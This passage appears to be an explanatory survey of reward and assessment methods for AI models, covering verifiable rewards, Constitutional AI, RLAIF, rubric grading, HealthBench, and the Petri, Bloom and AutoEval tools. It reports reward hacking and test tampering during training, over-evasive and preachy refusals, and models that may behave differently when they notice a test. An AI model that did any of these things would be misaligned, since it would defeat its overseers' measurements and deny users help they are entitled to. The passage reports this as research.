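DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Mechanical checks have weaknesses too, since a model may be able to tamper with the tests, but DeepSeek considered the checks reliable enough to train against for thousands of steps.

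R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and the model did poorly on writing and general questions. To fix this in the second model, R1, DeepSeek added example conversations for it to imitate and a reward that increased with the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable answers.

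For general requests, DeepSeek did use reward models. It trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model rather than by human raters. DeepSeek applied these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This finding fairly directly supports its decision to keep them out of reasoning training.

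### The method's role in 2026

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on search agents, calls verifiable rewards a standard component of training pipelines that many consider essential for better reasoning. Meta's *ARE* (2025) described them as easier to scale than reward models for reasoning, coding and tool use.

Reinforcement learning is still producing gains in coding, where programs can check much of the work. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model built on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition's further training raised the model's score from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode, the company's own benchmark, and from 21.5% to 27.3% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.

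Developers still use other kinds of score, though. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial training often combines verifiable rewards with RLHF. DeepSeek also still assesses writing through head-to-head comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, on one set of Chinese report-writing tasks, the company's V4-Pro model won 350 of 527 comparisons with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 162 and tied 15.

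### Silver and Sutton: learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make a broader case against relying on human ratings. They object to "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They say this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate.

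They illustrate this with the history of science. A model trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which a model that learns only from people's opinions cannot do.

Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which come from what happens after the model acts. A fitness assistant's reward could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor's on exam results, and a materials science agent's on the measured strength of a new alloy. Human reactions can also be grounded. Someone's opinion of a cake they have eaten qualifies, but an expert's prediction from reading the recipe doesn't. By this standard, a user's click to approve an agent's finished work on Agent Arena is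 much closer to a grounded reward than a contractor's preference between two pieces of untried advice.

The main example with a language-like task is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Earlier, DeepMind's AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself, and human players later adopted some of them.

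Human ratings limit a model to what raters can recognise as good. This limit may be looser than Silver and Sutton suggest, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't do or explain themselves. In 2017, for example, raters taught a simulated robot to do backflips without needing to be able to do one themselves.

Grounded signals are also proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them. A tutor rewarded for exam results might drill pupils on past papers and neglect the rest of the subject. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust how the reward combines different signals, so that a small amount of human data guides a large amount of automated learning. Users would still have the final say through their ratings, though Silver and Sutton concede that this doesn't guarantee that the model's goals will match people's.

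Another difficulty is that some results take far too long to arrive. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, which a proof checker can handle but trials of a new drug or a year of teaching cannot. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world experience is slow, and suggest that the delay could limit how fast AI improves itself.

Both men now run companies pursuing related ideas. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Silver's startup is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

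### Checks in assessment

The simplest mechanical assessment compares a model's answer with the correct one. AIME suits this because every answer is a whole number, so it is usually clear whether two answers match. Other subjects need more care with formatting. Yin and colleagues examined a small model's answers to 500 mathematics problems and found that 1.8% had correct reasoning but a wrongly formatted answer, which an exact check would count as wrong.

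Checking answers also doesn't remove the effect of chance. AIME has 30 problems a year, so if a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on a single run has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Yin and colleagues therefore used three years of problems and sampled 32 answers to each.

For code, assessors run the program against tests. They often keep some tests hidden so that a developer can't tailor a model to them and the model can't write code that handles only the listed cases. Even hidden tests cover only what their writers thought to test, and code can pass them all but fail a human review.

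Agents need an environment to act in, so researchers build simulated ones with built-in checks. *ARE* describes Gaia2, a set of 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks by chat message, but the mother replies by email, so the agent has to notice the switch and adapt.

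The checker compares the agent's actions that change something, such as sending a message, with a list of correct actions, and ignores how the agent searches for information. It checks details such as email addresses by exact match, but uses an AI judge for the text of a message, because an exact match would reject a good message that used different words. A benchmark of "verifiable" tasks can therefore depend partly on a language model's judgment.

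Formal proof checkers apply the strictest kind of check. The model writes a proof in a language with precise rules, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so persuasive writing can't get a faulty step through. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

When answers take little effort to check, assessors can also give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@N matters in practice when a program can pick out a correct attempt. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$.

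Pass@1 and Pass@1024 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 1%, and with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first problem's success rate to 50% and lowers the second's to zero, Pass@1 rises to 25%, but Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on mathematics most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024. The trained model also used fewer distinct strategies per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Across six benchmarks, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.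 So training on checkable problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but it can also bring out approaches that were previously too rare to see.

### Do the skills carry over to other work?

Most of the work people value, such as writing a good wedding speech, can't be checked mechanically. That includes most of what OpenAI's customers asked InstructGPT to do. Supporters of verifiable rewards can reply that mathematics and code teach general skills, such as breaking down a problem and looking for mistakes, that help with everything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists whether these skills transfer as an open question, along with how to design reliable rewards where no check exists.

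Skills learned on a checkable task don't always carry over, even to harder versions of the same task. Pang and Wang gave a model the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. The trained model got about 90% right on functions it hadn't seen, usually by working backwards through the code. But when the inputs and outputs had different lengths, which never happened in training, accuracy fell to 6%. The model often stopped working backwards and tried possible inputs one after another until it ran out of space. Adding training problems with only one correct input helped considerably, even though they looked less like the difficult test. Pang and Wang think these problems helped because they rewarded working backwards more strongly. The choice of training problems can matter a lot, and a high score on familiar problems doesn't show whether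 the model will use the same method on others.

Results are mixed on whether gains in one subject carry over to others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with strong mathematics scores, and found that some had carried their gains over to other tasks while others hadn't. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Their explanation is that training favours strategies that work on the training problems, which helps with tasks that need the same strategies and hurts with tasks that need different ones.

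Yin and colleagues provide the clearest comparison for ordinary conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model that had only been pretrained, on 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the prompts and the source of the score. The chat columns show the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the copy's answer to an older model's. The other columns show the percentage of problems solved.

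| Training prompts and score | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, mechanical check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
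| Half of each: check for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised the code score by 24 points with almost no programming prompts, so skills transfer between checkable tasks. The chat score improved too, though some of that gain probably came from a raw model learning to answer questions at all. The chat score then levelled off far below what chat training achieved. More checkable data doesn't seem to fix this, because a model trained on 46 times as many questions from a wide range of subjects scored about the same on chat.

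DeepSeek saw a similar limit in a much larger model. During R1's main stage of reasoning training, its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2% and its AlpacaEval score rose modestly, from 50.1% to 55.8%. The big improvement in chat came in the final stage, when DeepSeek added preference-based rewards: Arena-Hard went from 75.6% to 92.3%. (That gain may overstate the real improvement, because DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's own judging instructions to produce the preferences.)

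The Yin study also raises a problem for verifiable rewards in mathematics and coding, the subjects that suit them best. Chat training with a reward model, which never saw a correct answer, did almost as well on MATH500 and HumanEval as training with a mechanical check. If that held generally, developers would have less reason to build checks. But each of these runs used only about 61,000 attempts, roughly a ninetieth as many as R1-Zero, and DeepSeek's objection to reward models was that large-scale training exploits their flaws. Training with the mechanical check also scored slightly higher on AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the comparison. The check may therefore help most in long training runs on difficult problems, which this experiment was too small to test.

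## The case for AI judges that apply written standards

Mechanical checks can't score most of what people ask chat models to do, and human ratings leave the standard implicit in thousands of separate verdicts. Supporters of AI judges propose writing the standard down and having a language model apply it. People can then read, cite and dispute the principles, as *Living constitutions* (2026) points out. If a principle works badly, developers can rewrite it and have the judge score everything again, instead of paying people for a new set of ratings.

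Supporters also expect an AI judge to be more consistent than a changing group of human raters, who get tired and read the same instructions differently. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits this consistency for much of the success of AI feedback. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. Gehrmann asked two reasoning models whether news articles supported their summaries. The models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet an older model trained on people's verdicts predicted those verdicts better than either reasoning model.

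### Constitutional AI

The best-known version of the idea is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe training a model to handle harmful requests without human ratings of harm. Their earlier assistant, trained with RLHF, had become evasive because crowd workers rewarded non-answers to objectionable questions. After one such question, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

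The method has two stages. It starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it readily answers harmful requests. In the first stage, the model revises its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random, and the model criticises its answer in light of that principle.
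3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the problem.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

Anthropic used 182,831 harmful prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge compares them using a randomly chosen principle. Under one principle, the judge chooses the answer that is less harmful and more like what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. A reward model learns from the judge's comparisons, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. Anthropic kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so this first system relied partly on human ratings.

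The judge's verdict is a probability, which carries more information than a simple choice. If the judge gives answer A a probability $p$ of being better, the reward model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_A)-r_\theta(x,y_B)$$

The loss is lowest when $\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is a reward gap of about 0.85 for a 70% verdict. At 100%, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. This became a problem when Anthropic had the judge reason in writing before choosing, because its probabilities then moved close to 0 or 1 and the trained model's answers became more extreme. Anthropic got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at about 0.41.

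Crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm, and the new models were almost never evasive. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the models trained on human ratings were assessed by a different standard from the one they were trained to meet. The workers who supplied those ratings had simply chosen the less harmful answer, whereas those who assessed the finished models were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a written standard is easy to change than that an AI judge applies the same standard better than people do.

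Too much training also made models preachy or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Who writes the constitution

Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and said a wider group should develop future versions. Anthropic still uses the method, but its constitution has changed a lot. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that the January 2026 version moved away from a simple list of rules and towards teaching the model how to think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly.

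The change weakens the case made here, because a reader can predict fairly well how a judge will apply "don't encourage violence", but not how it will weigh several values against each other. Shany makes a related complaint in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He criticises Anthropic for assuming that the public wouldn't want the details, and thinks it should have published a more accessible version if it considered the document too difficult for most people.

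*Living constitutions* proposes keeping commitments based on human rights and democratic values relatively fixed, while letting the public help revise the more practical rules. That would give more people a say, though somebody would still have to decide which rules the public could help revise.

### AI feedback compared with human feedback

The name of Anthropic's second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), came to cover a wider method in which an AI judge makes some or all of the comparisons. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google ran the first careful comparison of RLAIF and RLHF. They trained copies of a small model on either human or AI comparisons. The AI judge, a much larger model, saw each pair of answers in both orders, and they averaged its verdicts to cancel any preference for the first answer. Human evaluators then assessed the results.

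| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless (64% before training) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. In direct comparisons, evaluators also chose the two kinds of model about equally often.

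A possible explanation is that the small model was learning from a stronger one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes research suggesting that this accounts for many of the gains from AI feedback. It can't account for all of them, because when Lee and colleagues used a judge the same size as the model being trained, evaluators still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

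They also tried training without a reward model. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the judge gave 8 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40%, the score before rescaling would be 7.6. The model trained this way won 74% of its comparisons with the starting model on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue.

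Later results are less favourable to AI feedback. *RLTHF* (2025) used a stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained models directly on the comparisons without a reward model. On summaries, the model trained on AI labels beat the starting model 59.2% of the time, close to the 60.2% for the model trained on human labels. On dialogue, the AI-labelled model won only 49.2% of the time, so training hadn't helped, while the human-labelled one won 55.7%. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these contests, so the result is unlikely to be explained by AI judges generally preferring AI-labelled models.

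*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested a cheaper kind of label, which a small classifier produces from a language model's internal activity. In a small test with human judges, training on these labels beat training on 50,000 original human labels with one method but did worse with another. AI feedback can clearly match human feedback on some tasks, but the result also depends on the training method. Lee and colleagues' near-tie therefore doesn't settle how the two compare for today's models.

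Lambert's rule of thumb helps explain the mixed results: human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. Random errors cancel out over many ratings, as with Arena's votes. But if an AI judge rates formal language slightly higher, collecting more ratings won't remove that bias, and reinforcement learning will make the model more formal. AI feedback should therefore work well where the judge's bias is small or harmless, and poorly where it affects what users care about.

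### Scoring with rubrics

A general principle such as "be helpful" leaves the judge a lot of room for interpretation. A rubric leaves less, because it lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. Either experts or a language model can write the criteria. Lambert reproduces instructions for a model to write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, using a reference answer as a guide. The model gives each desirable feature a weight from 1 to 5 and each common mistake a weight of −1 or −2.

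The judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. With $c_i=1$ for a criterion that is met and 0 otherwise, a common way of combining the verdicts is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

This divides the points earned by the most an answer could earn. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache while on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots:

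| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +2 | No | Yes |
| Tells the person to skip their warfarin | −4 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **8/10 = 0.8** | **6/10 = 0.6** |

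Answer B is more thorough but gives dangerous advice, and the penalty for that advice gives it the lower score. With a penalty of −2, the largest that Lambert's example instructions allow, the answers would tie. With −1, B would win by 0.9 to 0.8. The weights are value judgments, and a rubric with sensible criteria can still favor the wrong answer if its weights are poorly chosen.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, whether the answer is correct. Adding criteria can help during training, because when every attempt at a problem fails a pass-or-fail check, GRPO gets no training signal, but a rubric can still rank the attempts by how much each got right. Rubrics are also useful where a mechanical check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even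 when the final answer is right.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* gives some evidence that training on criteria tailored to each prompt produces answers people like. In a small blind test, human judges compared a trained model's answers with the original model's. The majority of human judges favoured the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. The majority of four AI judges favoured the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. Leaving out ties, the trained model won about 85% of the time with people and 83% with AI judges, so the main difference was that people called more ties. The human judges weren't experts, and the test didn't include a model trained on human ratings, so it doesn't show which training method works better.

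### HealthBench

The most closely studied rubrics are from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for medical conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries (Liu and Liu, 2025, *Dissecting HealthBench*). About 85% of the conversations are in English. Most are synthetic, and they average only about 108 words, so they may lack the odd phrasing and changes of subject found in real consultations.

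Most criteria apply to one conversation, while 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion separately. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same method to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. The grading used 41,180 criteria in total, about 30% of which described things the summary should avoid.

To test the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether particular answers met the consensus criteria. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so a judge that always said yes would be right in 77% of cases. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, which gives equal importance to "met" and "not met". For each verdict $v$,

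$$F_1(v)=\frac{2\,n_{\text{both}}}{2\,n_{\text{both}}+n_{\text{one}}}$$

where $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number of cases in which the judge and the physician both chose $v$, and $n_{\text{one}}$ is the number in which only one of them did. Macro F1 is the average for the two verdicts. The judge that always says yes gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only about 0.44.

Overall, AI judges seem to agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report an agreement score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a smaller judge, Gemma-4-31B, on the same data. It scored 0.698, while individual physicians scored 0.672 when compared with their colleagues. Physicians did better than AI judges in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a study of a Japanese version of HealthBench.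 On 52 conversations from the original data, physicians scored 0.728 with one another, and AI judges scored 0.667 to 0.674.

That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest came from the particular case. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations should therefore help a little.

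The judge does much better when physicians agree, so its apparent accuracy depends heavily on how clear the cases are. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians graded 197 items and agreed closely (kappa 0.897), and GPT-4.1 matched their final verdict on 189 of them, or 96%.

Small disagreements about criteria can also add up. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' overall scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, where a perfect answer scores 1. Such random differences mostly cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but they make any single answer's score unreliable. Differences between AI judges don't cancel out in the same way. Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria for specific conversations and stricter on the consensus criteria, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has scored them.

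### Automated audits of behaviour

Rubrics like these score an answer to a prepared prompt. Some behaviour, such as deceiving a user to reach a goal, may appear only after a long exchange, and people can't hold enough of these conversations to find every kind of failure. Anthropic's Petri, launched in October 2025, automates the work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any tools involved, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests). In Petri's first demonstration, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 such descriptions. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

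Petri passes the most worrying transcripts to people for review. This catches false alarms, but if the judge gives a deceptive conversation a good score, a person may never read it. To find problems the judge missed, people also need to read a sample of the transcripts that scored well.

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures one chosen behaviour in more depth. It generates many scenarios and reports how often the behaviour appears and how severe it is. Generating new scenarios also helps with a problem Anthropic describes, that published tests end up in the training data of later models and stop being informative. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that the tool's scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels, and that it reliably distinguished normal models from ones researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The comparison with misbehaving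 models is a useful test for missed problems because the researchers knew in advance which models were faulty, though a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident.

Both tools share a weakness that better judging can't fix. As IT Brief New Zealand notes in a report on Petri, a model may notice signs of a test and behave differently. Even a perfectly accurate judge would then give a good score to behaviour the model wouldn't show in real use.

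### The judge's own values

The main objection to AI judges is that their own values and mistakes enter the scores without anyone noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the preferences a model learns from AI feedback come from the system that did the labelling, rather than from a sample of people. A constitution may tell a judge to prefer the kinder answer, but the judge's training determines what it treats as kind. Researchers have also measured specific biases, including a tendency for judges to prefer their own writing.

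Bai and colleagues reply that developers can't avoid choosing some set of principles, and that relying on human ratings only hides the choice. It is easy to read 16 principles, but nobody can work out what tens of thousands of ratings jointly reward by reading them. This is a good argument for short constitutions but a weaker one for large collections of rubrics, since few people will read HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. It is weaker still when one model writes the criteria and another applies them.

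Supporters also suggest having the judge explain its verdicts, so that people can inspect the reasoning. But in Bai and colleagues' own experiments, the model's criticisms of its answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, even though the revisions that followed were generally less harmful. Since the quality of an explanation can differ from the quality of the result, a judge may also give a convincing explanation for a bad verdict.

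A more practical safeguard is to repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer. *JHealthBench-L* does this whenever the judge and a model under test come from the same company. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* repeated its assessments with Claude judges, whose agreement with the original verdicts had a kappa of 0.844 on HealthBench items and 0.905 on privacy. But on whether answers contained invented claims, the original GPT-based judge had a kappa of 0.638 with physicians, and the Claude-based judge only 0.369. A second judge can reveal a problem, but the researchers needed the physicians' verdicts to tell which judge was more reliable.

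## The case for combining people and automated graders

The physicians who settled which medical judge was more reliable needed to read only a sample of the answers. Supporters of combined methods want to organise most training and assessment this way. They argue that careful human judgment is scarce, so developers should reserve it for tasks that machines judge badly and use machines to extend it to everything else.

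The argument builds on Lambert's rule of thumb that human ratings are noisy and AI ratings are biased. A developer can collect thousands of cheap AI ratings to average out noise, then check them against a few hundred human ratings, which can reveal a bias. How much the developer gains depends on how it combines the two.

### AutoEval: predicting votes before people cast them

When a new model joins Arena, visitors take days to cast enough votes to rank it. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a provisional score in under an hour. The score comes from a reward model that Arena trained on millions of past votes.

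AutoEval rates a new model in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from Arena, each with an answer from a model that people have already voted on.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a "soft vote". A lead of 0.4, for instance, becomes a 60% vote for the better answer.
4. The usual ranking formula combines these soft votes with people's votes on all the other models.

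A soft vote has to be calibrated, meaning that when the reward model gives an answer 60%, people should choose that answer about 60% of the time. If the reward model gives a new model 60% on average against an equally varied set of rivals, but people would have split 55–45, the new model's lead would be 70 rating points instead of 35. Arena says that ties make calibration harder, because a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones. Tastes also change, so training has to give recent votes some influence without discarding older ones.

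Arena tested the system by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Such a correlation is fairly easy to reach when some models are much better than others, so the head-to-head results are more informative. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two more than 90% of the time when their live scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of comparisons, so the reward model detects very slight differences in voters' preferences.

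Arena also reports that its reward model predicts individual votes 8–10% more accurately than AI judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. That supports training on votes if the aim is to predict votes. It doesn't show that the reward model is a better judge of quality, because a model that learns from people who overlook factual errors will learn to overlook them too. (Arena launched a separate leaderboard in July that takes factual accuracy into account.)

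AutoEval also can't account for changes in taste after its training data ended, and it may misjudge a model whose style is unlike anything in that data. Arena therefore labels the scores as automated and updates them when enough people have voted. It suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full live test, since a mistake in shortlisting does limited harm.

### Adding votes and rubrics in one training reward

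Votes and written criteria can also be combined in training. Arena's *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026) describes combining a reward based on 5 million votes with rubric-based rewards. The training moved FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. Another generator, Ideogram 4, overtook every open-source model on the public list. The leaderboard ranks by votes, so these results show that people liked the images but don't show how closely the images matched the requests.

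*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by researchers at Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, explains why both rewards are useful. The study tested 11 image generators on 310 long, detailed prompts and used an AI judge to check whether each requested detail was present. Recraft V4 ranked 29th with Arena's voters but 4th of the 11 on this test, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th with voters and 10th on the test. Voters may overlook missing details, or notice them and still choose the more attractive picture.

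The check uses a list of yes-or-no questions that a language model writes from the prompt. If the prompt is for a brown dog in a red hat, the first question is whether there is a dog, and later questions are whether the dog is brown and wears a hat. If there is no dog, the later questions automatically get a "no", so that the judge doesn't give credit for a red hat on a cyclist. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". To test whether an AI judge could answer such questions, Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 of them, and the judge they chose for training gave the same answer 91.9% of the time.

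They then trained copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a smaller image generator, on one reward at a time. Training on HPSv3, a reward model built from about a million human comparisons, raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered the checklist score by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% but did not improve the preference scores.

Simply adding the two rewards can cause trouble, because the one that varies more dominates the total. Ban and colleagues instead apply GRPO's rescaling to each reward separately before adding. For image $j$ in a group of attempts at the same prompt, the combined advantage is

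$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_{k,j}$ is the image's score on reward $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer gives it. Here is an invented example with three images and equal weights:

| Image | Preference score | Checklist score | Advantage if the raw scores are added | Advantage if each is rescaled first |
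|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, misses half the details | 6 | 0.5 | +1.13 | +0.76 |
| Plainer, gets nearly everything | 4 | 0.9 | +0.18 | +1.39 |
| Poor on both | 2 | 0.4 | −1.30 | −2.15 |

With raw scores, the checklist hardly matters and training favours the attractive image. Rescaling makes the accurate one win.

In a training run on another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the combined reward raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. Training on either reward alone had lowered the other score. In 1,899 blind votes on images from the Stable Diffusion copies, people chose the combined version 64.1% of the time, but that average includes a 95.5% win rate against one very weak rival. The combined version won 55.9% of the time against the original model and 56.2% against a copy trained only on PickScore, the preference reward used in the combination.

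The rescaling seems to matter less than the choice of rewards. It won just 51.3% of comparisons against a plain weighted sum of the same two rewards, which could be chance on a test of 1,000 prompts. A copy trained on a mixture of four existing reward models won only 38.2% against the untrained original. A second score helps if it catches what the first one misses, but Ban and colleagues think all four models shared a bias towards attractive pictures, which the mixture amplified. *Strong Reward Only*, another paper on image generators, similarly finds that using several rewards doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking, and that the outcome depends on how reliable each reward is.

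It is less clear that the taste component has to come from votes. When Ban and colleagues replaced the preference reward with a checklist about visual quality, the checklist version did slightly worse, by 1.7 percentage points, and needed about ten times as much computing. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) object that vote-trained reward models are expensive to train, hard to adapt and opaque. They propose deriving written rules from people's choices instead, which would keep the human evidence and let developers read what the reward favours.

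Researchers can also use human work to repair a rubric. A team at Meta removed sections from published computer-science papers and had a model write replacements. AI judges preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and a judge with a standard rubric scored the model's version higher every time, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The team then adjusted the grader to favour the experts' originals and trained a writing model against it. They reported substantial gains, but the human evidence consisted of 38 judgments, 18 of them by the study's own authors on sections of their own papers. The approach also assumes that the published version is always better, which is sometimes false.

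### Sending each item to a person or a machine

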